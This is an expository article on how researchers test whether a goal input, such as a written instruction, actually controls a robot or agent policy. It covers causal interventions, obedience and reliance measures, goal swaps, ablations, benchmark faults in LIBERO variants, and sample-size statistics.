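# Experimental tests of whether a goal input controls an agent's behavior

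## Goal inputs and what it means for one to control behavior

A goal-conditioned agent is a program or robot that takes observations of its surroundings and a separate goal input, which is meant to specify what the agent should achieve. The goal input may be a picture of a finished arrangement, a number that stands for a task, or a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Engineers like this design because users can give one trained system many different jobs by changing the goal input instead of retraining the system.

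An agent can receive a goal input without being controlled by it, because its surroundings often reveal the task. If a robot has only ever seen a certain kitchen when its task was to open the drawer, it can open the drawer there without using the goal input, and it will score about as well as a robot that does use it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, robotics and language modeling have developed experiments to distinguish these two cases, mostly by changing the goal input while keeping the environment the same.

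### Policies with a goal input

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An ordinary policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in the current state s. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) also takes a goal g, so the same state can lead to different actions under different goals. The notation also allows a policy whose goal input has no effect, with π(a | s, g) = π(a | s) for every g.

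The most literal goal is a target state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) pairs each goal g with a yes-or-no test, f_g(s), of whether state s satisfies it. A goal can specify the whole state or a single property of it, such as the x coordinate of a point. In the paper's experiments with a simulated robot arm, each goal was a three-dimensional position for a box or puck, and the arm succeeded when the object was within a set distance of that position.

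A goal code is more arbitrary. It is an index or a vector, and *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) describes its role as simply indicating which reward function the agent is trying to maximize. A code such as 7 doesn't resemble anything in the world, so it gets its meaning only from training. An instruction, which is a goal input in words, may be just as arbitrary to a network. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared robot policies given embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) of full task descriptions with policies given embeddings of bare task IDs, and found that the descriptions gave no better performance.

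*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines any goal as a pair (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact code or embedding and R_g is a function that measures progress toward the goal. This split is useful for testing because the agent receives z_g and the experimenter scores the agent with R_g. The goal input controls behavior to the extent that changing z_g moves the agent toward a high score on the matching R_g.

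There are two main ways to train an agent to pursue goals. In behavioral cloning, people demonstrate tasks and a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state and the goal. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a reward when it meets its goal, which may almost never happen early in training. Hindsight relabeling addresses this by treating a state the agent later reached as if it had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The miss teaches little about scoring, but the shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right. Their algorithm stores each step of an episode twice, once with its original goal and again with a goal the agent did reach, such as the final state. This is valid because the goal affects only the agent's choices, not the physics.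 On a puzzle in which the agent flips n bits one at a time to match a target, a standard algorithm succeeded only up to n = 13, but with relabeling it succeeded up to n = 50. Behavioral cloning can also use relabeling, by treating a later state in any recording as the goal.

None of this guarantees that the trained network uses g. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) argue in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that a policy comes to depend on the goal only when the goal adds information about the action beyond what the state gives. They call this added information action-goal mutual information.

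### Why a high score is not enough

Suppose a robot must fetch either a cup or a bowl, and its goal input is the word "cup" or "bowl". Out of every 100 training episodes, on average, 45 pair green walls with "cup", 45 pair white walls with "bowl", 5 pair green walls with "bowl", and 5 pair white walls with "cup", so wall color predicts the goal 90% of the time. Wall color is a scene cue, meaning something in the observation, other than the goal input, that predicts which goal was usual in training.

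A policy that uses only the wall color, fetching the cup in green rooms and the bowl in white ones, succeeds in 90 of the 100 episodes. So does a policy that always reads the word correctly but drops one object in ten. Testing both robots in new rooms does not distinguish them if wall color matches the requested object as often as before. The test has to use rooms where that pairing is broken. Experimenters used the same method when they moved a coin away from the end of a game level and found that the agent still ran to the end.

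de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the same trap in driving. Their illustrative car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that copies the driver from camera images can learn to brake when the light is on. That rule fits the recordings, including recordings held back from training, and it fails on the road. They also cite results by Wang and colleagues from a driving simulator. Policies that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than policies that did not (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), yet they drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

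### Observing a goal and setting one

A causal diagram of the cup-and-bowl robot has three arrows, each running from a cause to something it affects.

```
scene -----> goal
    \         /
     v       v
      action
```

The scene influences both the goal (people tend to want cups in green rooms) and the action, and the question is whether the goal also influences the action. Even if it doesn't, goal and action are correlated because the scene influences both. Among ordinary episodes with the goal "cup", 90% take place in green rooms, so the wall-only robot, which acts on wall color and ignores the goal, fetches the cup in 90% of them. It fetches the cup in only 10% of the episodes with the goal "bowl". A plot of its actions against its goals would therefore look like that of a robot that follows its goal 90% of the time.

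An intervention removes the confusion. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines do(x) as deleting the mechanism that normally sets a variable, putting the constant x in its place, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On the diagram, the arrow from scene to goal disappears. In the laboratory, the experimenter picks the word without regard to the wall, say by tossing a coin. With s as the room and a as the object the robot fetches, observing and intervening differ in one factor:

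P(a | g) = Σ_s P(s | g) π(a | s, g)

P(a | do(g)) = Σ_s P(s) π(a | s, g)

The first line weights each room by how often it occurs with the goal, and the second by how common the room is overall. For the wall-only robot, the observed chance of fetching the cup is 0.9 given "cup" and 0.1 given "bowl", a gap of 80 percentage points. Under intervention, the chance is 0.5 for both words, so the gap is zero.

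Real data do not always follow this causal order. Liu and colleagues generated LIBERO's task instructions first and then chose scene layouts to match, so the goal shapes the scene. In hindsight-relabeled data, the action comes first and the goal is then set to the outcome it reached. The remedy in both cases is to fix the scene before choosing the goal. If an experimenter instead drew a LIBERO instruction at random and let the generator build a matching scene, the goal would be randomized, but the scene would still reveal it, so the test could not show whether the goal input controls behavior.

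### Sensitivity, reliance and obedience

"Uses its goal input" can mean several things, and experiments measure different ones.

Sensitivity is any change in the agent's actions when the goal input changes, whether or not it is the right change. Reliance is the share of its success that the agent loses when it receives a wrong goal but is still scored on the original task. It is calculated as the difference between success with the right goal and success with the wrong one, divided by success with the right one. Obedience is how often the agent pursues the goal it receives when the experimenter chooses that goal independently of the scene. The agent does not have to achieve the goal, so a robot that goes for the right cup but drops it counts as having obeyed.

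The four versions of the cup-and-bowl robot below all succeed in 90% of ordinary episodes. The reliance measurement uses the other object's name as the wrong goal, and the obedience measurement uses a coin toss to pick the goal word.

| Robot | Sensitive? | Reliance | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the word, drops one object in ten | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Looks only at the wall | no | 0% | 50% |
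| Looks only at the wall, but moves more slowly when word and wall disagree | yes | 0% | 50% |
| Fetches the object when word and wall agree, stands still when they disagree | yes | 100% | 50% |

The slow robot is sensitive to the word but doesn't obey it, since the word changes how it moves but never what it fetches. The robot that stands still is more worrying. It never fetches a bowl from a green room, whatever the word, but its behavior changes completely with the word, and wrong words reduce its success from 90% to zero. Anyone who measured only sensitivity and reliance would therefore conclude that it follows orders. It scores 50% on obedience only because the word and wall happen to agree on half the coin tosses, and the wall-only robot scores on those too. An agent that ignores its input would score 50% with two equally likely goals and 10% with ten, so an obedience figure means little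 without this baseline.

### Robot policies and the LIBERO suites

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) restricts the term to systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes models that only choose among predefined skills. Developers usually take a vision-language model pretrained on internet-scale images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations.

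The demonstrations are where the scene cues get in. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that operators usually repeat one task in one fixed scene, so that a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, add that a scene permits many tasks while the demonstrations cover only a few of them. Lian and colleagues write the consequence with Bayes' rule, where v is the image and ℓ the instruction:

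π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

If the image already determines the instruction, the last two probabilities are both close to 1 and cancel, leaving p(a | v), the probability of an action given only the image. On 24 tasks from the simulated benchmark RoboCasa, their policy trained on images alone succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the version with instructions.

Most of these questions arise in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Liu and colleagues built to study robots that learn one task after another. It has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Work on VLAs typically reports results on four suites of ten tasks each, which differ in how much the scene reveals about the task. The scene counts below come from *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), and the success rates come from Lian and colleagues, who trained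 one policy with instructions and one without.

| Suite | Scenes | What differs between tasks | Success, images only | Success, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | what to do | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| Object | 10 | which grocery item goes in the basket | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 1 | which of two identical bowls goes on the plate | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 9 | a multi-step task, usually with its own scene | 86.0% | 92.0% |

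In the Goal suite, every task starts from the same tabletop. According to *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), it holds a stove, a wine rack, a cabinet and a few loose objects, such as a plate, a bowl and a bottle of wine. The robot might have to open a drawer, push the plate or turn on the stove, and the image doesn't show which. A policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks would score 10%, close to the 9.8% score. In the Object suite, the target might be ketchup or orange juice, but each target comes with its own arrangement of other groceries, so the layout identifies the task.

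Sources disagree about whether Spatial tasks require the instruction. Two identical black bowls are in view and the instruction picks one by its position, so Trinh and colleagues count the choice of bowl as something language must supply. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, call the instruction redundant because each task has its own initial placement, which reveals the correct bowl. The 90.2% result supports Xie and Alanwar, since it means that a policy that had never seen an instruction chose the right bowl at least 90% of the time.

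A result from one suite may not hold in another, because the same kind of policy can follow instructions in one and not in the other. Xie and Alanwar gave OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene. Policies with this design completed the instructed task in 97% of episodes on the Goal suite and in 0 to 1% on the Object suite.

On Object, robots like the slow one in the wall example are common. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies there, two of them VLAs. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut success by 13% to 51% of its original level, so all four reacted to the words. But when the instruction named a different object, visible and within reach, the policies went for that object in only 0.5 to 13.0% of trials and for the old target in 86.5 to 98.3%. π0.5, a VLA, went for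 the newly named object most often, in 13% of trials. Its success on the original task was 98.2% with the right instruction and 69.5% with the wrong one, so its reliance was about 29%.

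## Setting up a fair test

When Jiang and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO's Object suite, it went for the newly named item in only 13% of trials. This was evidence about how π0.5 uses instructions because the item was in view and within reach. If the item hadn't been in the scene, the same figure wouldn't have shown whether π0.5 follows instructions. Much of the work in testing an agent's goal input is preparation of this kind, and mistakes in it can make an agent that follows its goal input appear to ignore it, or the reverse.

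### Which goals are possible

Testers start by listing the goals an agent could achieve in each scene. A goal belongs on the list if the objects it needs are present and within reach, the starting state doesn't already satisfy it, and the agent can achieve it within the time limit. In a simulator, each goal comes with a condition that software can check, such as the bowl being on the plate, so a program can do part of this work.

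Xie and Alanwar listed the other tasks a robot could do from each task's starting scene in LIBERO. They counted nine per scene in the Goal suite, five in Object and none in Spatial. All ten Spatial tasks end with the bowl on the plate, so checking for that can't show which instruction the robot followed.

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule. They gave each scene the instruction from the task five places along in its suite, then checked whether the scene contained every object and fixture in that task's goal. All the swaps passed on Goal and Spatial, six of ten passed on Object, and none passed on Long. But a swap can pass this check and still be impossible. Every Spatial scene has the bowls and the plate, but an instruction can ask for the bowl on the stove when no bowl is there. On Long, a robot that carries on with its usual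 task after an impossible request isn't clearly disobeying.

A software update can change the list too. *LA-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that in newer releases of MuJoCo, the physics simulator it used for LIBERO, a bowl that should start on top of a ramekin comes off it when the scene resets. Time limits also need care. LIBERO normally allows 280 steps on Object and 520 on Long, and a robot that reaches toward the usual object before correcting itself may run out of time on a goal it would otherwise have achieved.

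### Whether the agent can achieve them

A robot that can't open drawers will leave the drawer shut even if it interprets the request correctly. Testers therefore first run each goal with its usual instruction and scene, and compare the results with published ones.

Li and colleagues found a serious fault with this check. Their copy of OpenVLA-OFT came within 1.1 percentage points of its published success rate on all four suites. But base OpenVLA, the older policy it derives from, succeeded in only 30.0% of 20 Spatial episodes, compared with a published rate of 84.7%. There was no error message, and the robot's movements looked plausible. The cause was a modified software library that OpenVLA-OFT needs, which has the same version number as the standard one. The modified library lets each position in the policy's input draw on later positions, which the standard library prevents. With the standard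 library, base OpenVLA's success rate rose to 85.6%. Changing the instruction changed the robot's actions even in the faulty set-up, so a test of sensitivity alone would not have revealed the fault.

Testers should check competence separately for each goal, because an agent with a high average success rate can still do badly on some goals. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.4% of Long episodes overall, but in only 74% of those where it had to put two moka pots on the stove. If it completes that task in 70% of test episodes, it may be following the goal nearly every time and failing mostly from lack of skill.

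The check is harder when training never paired the goal with the scene, because there are no ordinary conditions to run it in. Fang and colleagues found a partial substitute. They asked π0.5 for background objects in LIBERO's Spatial scenes, and it completed 24.4% of the tasks. When they removed the object it had learned to pick up there, it completed 54.4%. The usual object was clearly drawing the robot away, but the robot still failed almost half the time without it, so some of the failures in the original scenes probably happened because the robot couldn't do the task.

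### Assigning goals and starting states

The experimenter next has to choose goals independently of the scenes. They can either draw a goal at random for every episode or run every feasible goal in every scene. The second method spreads the goals evenly without relying on chance. Xie and Alanwar used it on the Goal suite with 10 starting scenes, 9 swapped instructions for each and 5 starting states, for a total of 450 episodes.

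These swaps exclude each scene's own instruction, so an agent that always did the scene's usual task would score zero on obedience. It would score 10% if the usual task were one of ten equally likely goals. On the Goal suite, where the scene has no single usual task, an agent that always turned on the stove would still score 10%, because one in ten of the swapped instructions is to turn on the stove.

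Li and colleagues used a fixed rule that gives each scene only one alternative goal. A trained policy can't exploit this pairing because it never saw it in training, but each suite's result comes from only ten combinations. One odd combination, such as two tasks that begin with the same movement, accounts for a tenth of the score.

Comparisons between two conditions are more precise when both start from identical states. If the bowl lies in an awkward spot, it does so under both the right goal and the wrong one, so the difficulty largely cancels out. LIBERO stores 50 starting states for each task, which makes pairing easy in principle. Li and colleagues logged a hash of each starting state, a short code computed from its contents, so that they could verify that the pairs matched.

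### Scoring every goal

A fair test must check whether the robot completed each candidate goal, whereas many evaluations check only one particular task. Each episode then has one of four outcomes: the robot completes the given goal, the scene's usual goal, another goal, or none. Episodes in which the random draw picks the usual goal need a separate count, because the first two outcomes are then the same.

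Xie and Alanwar checked every task's goal condition during each episode and recorded the first one the robot met. On Object, with swapped instructions, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. Had they scored only the usual task, they would have seen success fall to 30% and might have concluded that the robot was following its instructions closely, when it most often completed neither task. The 42% could still include different faults, such as delivering a third item to the basket, or freezing or dropping things.

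Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each alternative, then tested it on a real robot arm, giving every instruction ten times. The table below breaks down the results for four of the alternative instructions. Each cell gives the number of trials in which the robot went for that object, with the number it completed in parentheses.

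| Instruction | Named object | Usual object | Another object | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Fanta | 9 (6) | 1 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the mustard | 6 (3) | 3 (3) | 1 (0) | 0 |
| Pick up the Pringles | 8 (2) | 0 | 2 (1) | 0 |
| Pick up the cup on the left | 2 (1) | 8 (8) | 0 | 0 |

The robot's completion rates were similar for the Pringles (20%) and the left cup (10%), but its attempt rates were nearly opposite. It usually went for the Pringles when asked but failed to pick them up. When asked for the left cup, it usually went for the middle one instead and picked it up perfectly.

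### Attempts and completions

Obedience is about what the agent pursues, so attempts are the more natural measure, but researchers have to define what counts as one. In LIBERO-CF, their simulated benchmark of alternative instructions, Fang and colleagues count any contact between the gripper and the named object. A robot can touch two objects in one episode, so on one suite the contact rates for the named and usual objects add up to 108%. Counting only the first contact removes the overlap, but it also counts an accidental brush against a nearby object as an attempt and misses a robot that starts toward the wrong object and then corrects itself.

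When several goals involve the same object, touching it doesn't show which goal the robot is attempting. In LIBERO's Goal suite, the robot may have to put the same bowl on the plate, on the stove or on top of the cabinet, so an attempt has to mean carrying the bowl toward a particular destination.

Completion is easier to score automatically, and it rules out lucky touches. Its main drawback is that it mixes obedience with skill, but it can also miss disobedience. Fang and colleagues trained a robot to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for only the apple, it often added the banana. A program that ended the episode as soon as the apple was on the tray would have counted this as obedience. When they asked for the banana first, the robot often began with the apple, and checking only the finished tray would have missed that.

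It is best to record both measures. Dividing the completion rate in the test by the rate under ordinary conditions gives a rough cross-check. If a robot normally completes a task 74% of the time and completes it in 37% of test episodes, it was probably pursuing that goal in about half of them. This assumes the robot is no clumsier under test conditions, which may be false.

### How many episodes

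Suppose an agent obeys in a proportion p of n independent episodes. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50% obedience and 100 episodes, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or about 10 percentage points. An agent that obeyed in half of its episodes could have a true rate anywhere from 40% to 60%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes 385 episodes, and 3 points takes 1,068.

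The formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. If an agent never obeys in 100 episodes, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Li and colleagues used, puts the upper limit at 3.7%. It is also better for small samples. In the table above, the robot went for the mustard in 6 of 10 trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 31% to 83%.

These calculations treat episodes as independent, but episodes of the same task tend to turn out alike. When Xie and Alanwar made OpenVLA-OFT's instructions unreadable on Spatial, for example, it tended to succeed in nearly all episodes of a task or nearly none. More episodes of the same ten tasks would add little information about an eleventh. Li and colleagues found that rewording the instruction lowered base OpenVLA's success on Spatial by 38.0 points. The interval was 31.2 to 44.8 points when they allowed only for variation between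 episodes, but 21.6 to 53.2 when they also allowed for variation between tasks. Testers who want to generalize to new tasks should therefore add tasks before they add episodes.

For a paired comparison, the important quantity is d, the proportion of pairs in which the outcome differs. The smallest effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

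2.8 × √(d / n)

Even when nothing has changed between two runs, d can be above zero. Li and colleagues ran one configuration of OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting states, and the outcome differed in 21 of them, or 4.2%. The policy chooses its actions deterministically, but rounding in its low-precision arithmetic can vary with how busy the graphics processor is, and this caused the differences. Putting d = 0.042 and n = 500 into the formula gives 2.6 points, the figure they report. If a wrong goal lowered success by 2 points in an experiment of that size, the drop could easily be noise.

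That figure is close to a best case. Two runs of base OpenVLA had different outcomes in 8% of 250 episodes, and the formula gives about 5 points for that rate. Two 100-episode runs on Long had success rates of 50% and 55%. Real goal changes also alter more outcomes than rounding does, which raises d. Testers can run a short pilot to get a realistic value of d. They should then fix n, because adding episodes until a difference looks significant makes false positives much more likely.

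### Recording what the agent received

Everything so far assumes that the agent gets the goal the experimenter chose. Several widely used tests have failed on this point.

LIBERO-Plus is a benchmark that alters LIBERO's tasks in seven ways, including camera angle, lighting and wording, to make 10,030 test variants. Its designers meant to change the instruction in only 1,537 of them. Clémente and colleagues found that the released evaluation program had appended stray text to the instructions of the other 8,493. The program takes the instruction from each variant's file name, which also contains the settings for the alteration. A robot might therefore receive the correct sentence followed by "light 1" or "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". The lighting variants, for example, tested the effects of lighting and garbled instructions together.

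Clémente and colleagues then ran the same policies with the original and corrected text. Most of these policies are world-action models, which learn both to act in a scene and to predict how it will change. La-JEPA S is the smallest version of their own policy.

| Policy | Success, released text | Success, corrected text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 51.5% | 70.8% | +19.3 |
| LeapBot-WA | 71.7% | 79.7% | +8.1 |
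| La-JEPA S | 80.0% | 86.3% | +6.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 80.8% | 84.9% | +4.1 |
| π0.5 | 84.3% | 85.7% | +1.4 |
| NowWAM | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.0 |

The correction changed the rankings. The largest La-JEPA trailed NowWAM by about 2 points with the released text and led it by 1.8 with the corrected text. This change favors La-JEPA's developers, but other papers have confirmed the fault. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) also counts 8,493 affected variants, spread almost evenly over the four suites, and *GenPA* (2026) describes removing the stray text from the same number. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, the 1,537 reworded variants serve as a control because their instructions were identical before and after the repair. Success on them moved by at most 1.0 point for any policy and suite.

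NowWAM's score may be unchanged because the policy uses the instruction and is unaffected by the stray ending, or because it makes little use of the instruction at all. Stray text would not change the score of a policy that did not use its instructions, so such a policy would have appeared robust on the faulty benchmark.

The repair can also go wrong. Clémente and colleagues report that the developers of another policy, Flex-π, had already noticed the problem and substituted descriptions from the benchmark's task files. Only 2,351 of the 8,493 replacements matched the instructions used in training, so most variants still tested unfamiliar wording. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports results with the stray text left in. Published LIBERO-Plus scores may therefore come from different inputs, and readers can't compare them without knowing which text each policy received.

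A fault in LIBERO-PRO, another modified version of LIBERO, is more directly relevant to obedience. One of its tests changes the task. According to *RageVLA* (2026), the usual evaluation programs take the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes. They therefore give the robot the old instruction but score it on the new task, so a perfectly obedient robot would fail. In an independent re-evaluation that *RageVLA* cites, π0.5 scored 4% on this test with the old instruction and 26% with the right one.

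Testers should save the exact goal input that reaches the policy, after all software processing. *MiniWAM* (2026) describes keeping three versions of every LIBERO-Plus instruction: the released text, the cleaned text that the policy receives, and the original LIBERO sentence. Testers should also log which policy ran. Li and colleagues discovered that their program had matched control methods by the first few letters of their names, and had therefore rerun the baseline in place of one new method. Their logs now record the method that the program actually loads.

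## Removing or corrupting the goal input

The simplest test of a goal input is to remove it and see whether the agent still succeeds. This is a form of ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system to find out what it contributes. The results are easy to misread, partly because the agent still acts in a scene when the goal input is missing or unreadable. This default behavior is often a complete task that nobody requested.

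### What to put in place of the goal

Removing a goal input means replacing it with something else, even if only an empty string. Each replacement keeps some features of the original input and adds others that did not appear in the agent's training.

| Replacement | What it keeps | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | any text around the instruction | the missing goal |
| Gibberish | roughly the length of the text | the letter sequences |
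| Random sentence | real words and sentence structure | the topic, and often the form |
| Average goal vector | the average of each number in the input | often the vector itself |
| Goal from another episode | a real goal, at its usual frequency | often its pairing with the scene |
| Separate policy trained with no goal | the scenes and demonstrated actions | nothing, but it is a different network |

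An "empty" instruction can mean different things, even within one study. When Fang and colleagues trained image-only versions of their policies, they kept OpenVLA-OFT's surrounding prompt and left the instruction blank, but they removed the language input altogether for π0 and π0.5.

Jiang and colleagues generated random sentences by filling ten templates with words from lists. This method can produce sentences such as "A rusty trophy has been spotted beside the volcano." They didn't check the words against the scene. One template asks the robot to find something and bring it somewhere, and the noun list includes milk, so a few of the sentences could ask for an object that is on the table.

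An average goal vector suits agents whose goals are numbers, but it may not remove the goal. If half the training goals are to move a block to 0 cm and half are to move it to 100 cm, the average is 50 cm, which is still a specific target. If the goal is instead coded as a 1 in one of ten positions and 0 elsewhere, and all ten goals are equally common, the average is 0.1 in every position. This vector matches no goal, so the network may respond unpredictably.

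Drawing goals from other episodes avoids unusual inputs, but the drawn goal is sometimes the right one by chance. The agent may also do worse on the original task because it is competently carrying out the new goal. Tests that use well-formed but wrong goals are better treated as goal swaps, in which the agent is scored on every candidate goal.

### Results on LIBERO

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave policies empty instructions on all four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object barely changed, and they concluded that in practice the policy works more like one with no language input. They reported a significant drop only on Long, and suggested that long tasks need more guidance from the instruction. But Xie and Alanwar, citing the same study, say the policy lost most of its success on Goal, and later experiments support this.

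The table below shows success rates from two of those experiments. Fang and colleagues removed the instruction, and Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence. With the right instruction, every policy succeeded in at least 92% of episodes on every suite, except for π0 on Long (85.2%).

| Policy | Replacement | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | none given | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
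| π0 | none given | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | none given | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0.5 | random sentence | 66.4% | 64.9% | 11.7% | 78.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | random sentence | 53.2% | 52.8% | 4.0% | 59.6% |
| Fast-WAM | random sentence | 37.4% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 47.6% |
| LingBot-VA | random sentence | 75.2% | 49.2% | 12.0% | 79.8% |

On Goal, where every task starts from the same tabletop, no policy's success rate stayed above 12%. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports a similar drop for another policy, from 96.8% to 8.8%. The drop on Goal is not visible in the averages across the suites, which were 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 51.7% for π0.5.

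Results on the other suites are less consistent. Fast-WAM did much better on Object than on Spatial, and LingBot-VA did the reverse. The policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions reached 99.6% and 90.2%, so the images contain enough information for high scores on both suites. The scenes alone therefore can't explain the contrast. Training also affects success rates, even among policies with the same design. With unreadable instructions, Xie and Alanwar's OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 61 to 64% of Spatial episodes when trained on that suite alone, and in 82 to 86% when trained on all four.

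### Default behavior

Xie and Alanwar recorded which task the robot completed on Goal. When OpenVLA-OFT received gibberish or an empty string, it carried out a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. It completed the instructed task in 10 to 13% of episodes, but only because the instructed task was sometimes the default, so a score of 10% is not evidence of even weak instruction following. π0.5 behaved the same way and scored 7 to 12%.

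In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) extended this to six policies. They used 200 starting states from the Goal suite, 20 per task, and checked after every step whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks. The "original task" below is the one that LIBERO pairs with the starting state.

| Policy | Original task, right instruction | Original task, empty instruction | Any task, empty instruction | Most common task, empty instruction |
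|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 9.0% | 94.0% | bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, further trained by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 6.5% | 63.0% | wine bottle on rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 5.0% | 56.5% | bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, official version | 96.0% | 3.0% | 43.5% | bowl on cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 2.5% | 30.5% | bowl on plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | almost none |

For the five policies that regularly completed some task, the success rate on the original task was about a tenth of the rate for completing any task. This would be expected if the robot's choice of task were unrelated to the original one. In most of its failed episodes, π0.5 was competently doing an unrequested task.

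The policies had different defaults on the same tabletop, so the scene can't determine them. Each policy's most common task was the same whether the instruction was an empty string, "do something" or "xxx". In scenes with one usual task, the default tends to be that task. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 no instruction in 50 trials on their modified Spatial scenes, its grasps clustered around the object it had learned to pick up there.

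### Acting without an instruction

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the robots would stay still. They counted an episode as a "non-start" only if the arm moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed nothing. With an empty instruction, none of the six policies had a non-start in 200 episodes. SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 episodes. When told to "do something", it usually touched nothing but still moved its arm, typically by about 42 cm.

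They trace this to the demonstrations, each of which begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some developers also delete the steps in which the robot is motionless. The network therefore has no examples of waiting to learn from, and it produces a movement for any input.

Blocking the robot whenever the instruction is empty wouldn't stop it from acting on meaningless or impossible requests. The two versions of GR00T completed one of the ten ordinary tasks in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes when given instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". They carried out feasible instructions for a different task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. On this tabletop, the instruction controlled which task the policies did, but they often did a task even when the instruction didn't call for one they could do.

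When "if no task is given do not move" was added to the instruction, every policy still started moving in every episode, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks. Retraining GR00T worked better. Jang and colleagues replaced 15% of its training instructions with empty, neutral or random text and paired them with a command to hold still. The resulting policies completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes with empty or meaningless instructions, although their arms often drifted more than 5 cm. But when asked for objects that weren't there, they still completed some task in 66 to 70% of episodes, so they had learned to recognize text that doesn't look like a request but not requests that can't be met.

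### If success stays the same

Unchanged success shows that the agent didn't need the goal input in that scene, but the agent may still be able to use it. For example, a cup-and-bowl robot might obey any word it receives but go by wall color when the word is missing. With no word, it would succeed in 90% of ordinary episodes, the same as a robot that only looks at the wall. Yet its obedience would be 100%, compared with 50% for the other robot.

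Xie and Alanwar tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites. It succeeded in 100% of Object episodes with unreadable instructions, yet it completed the instructed task in 98% of Goal episodes with swapped instructions. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that OpenVLA-OFT disregards language fits its behavior on Object, but not its behavior overall.

A robot's default behavior can also hide the effect of a goal input, because deleting an instruction may change very little when it asks for what the robot would have done anyway. Jang and colleagues tested a safeguard that plans the robot's first movements twice, once with the given instruction and once with an empty one, and lets the robot act only if the two plans differ by more than the policy's usual random variation. The safeguard worked well for five policies, but it wrongly blocked π0.5 on 22.0% of genuine instructions. Those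 cases were concentrated in three tasks, one of which was π0.5's most common default.

A less interesting possibility is that the corruption left the goal readable. Jiang and colleagues also replaced object names in the instructions with random nouns, and π0.5 still succeeded in 96.6% of Object episodes. But their program replaced only words on a list of 45 object names, which includes "butter" and "sauce" but not "milk", "ketchup", "soup", "juice" or "dressing". Five of the ten targets on Object therefore kept their full names, so the result is weak evidence that π0.5 didn't need to know the target's name. The random sentences, which replaced the whole instruction, are a better test, and π0.5 succeeded in 64.9% of episodes with them.

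### If success falls

A fall in success is stronger evidence that the input matters, but the replacement may only have disrupted the network. For example, the cup-and-bowl robot could choose objects entirely by wall color and still freeze whenever its word input was blank. Its success would fall from 90% to zero, even though the word had never influenced which object it fetched.

π0's results raise this problem. Without instructions, it succeeded in 28.0% of Spatial episodes and 26.8% of Object episodes, on suites where a policy trained from the start on images alone does very well. π0 may have learned to take the task from the words instead, or the missing text may have disrupted its movements. Its success rate can't distinguish these explanations, and the comparison with the image-only policy is inexact because the two have different designs.

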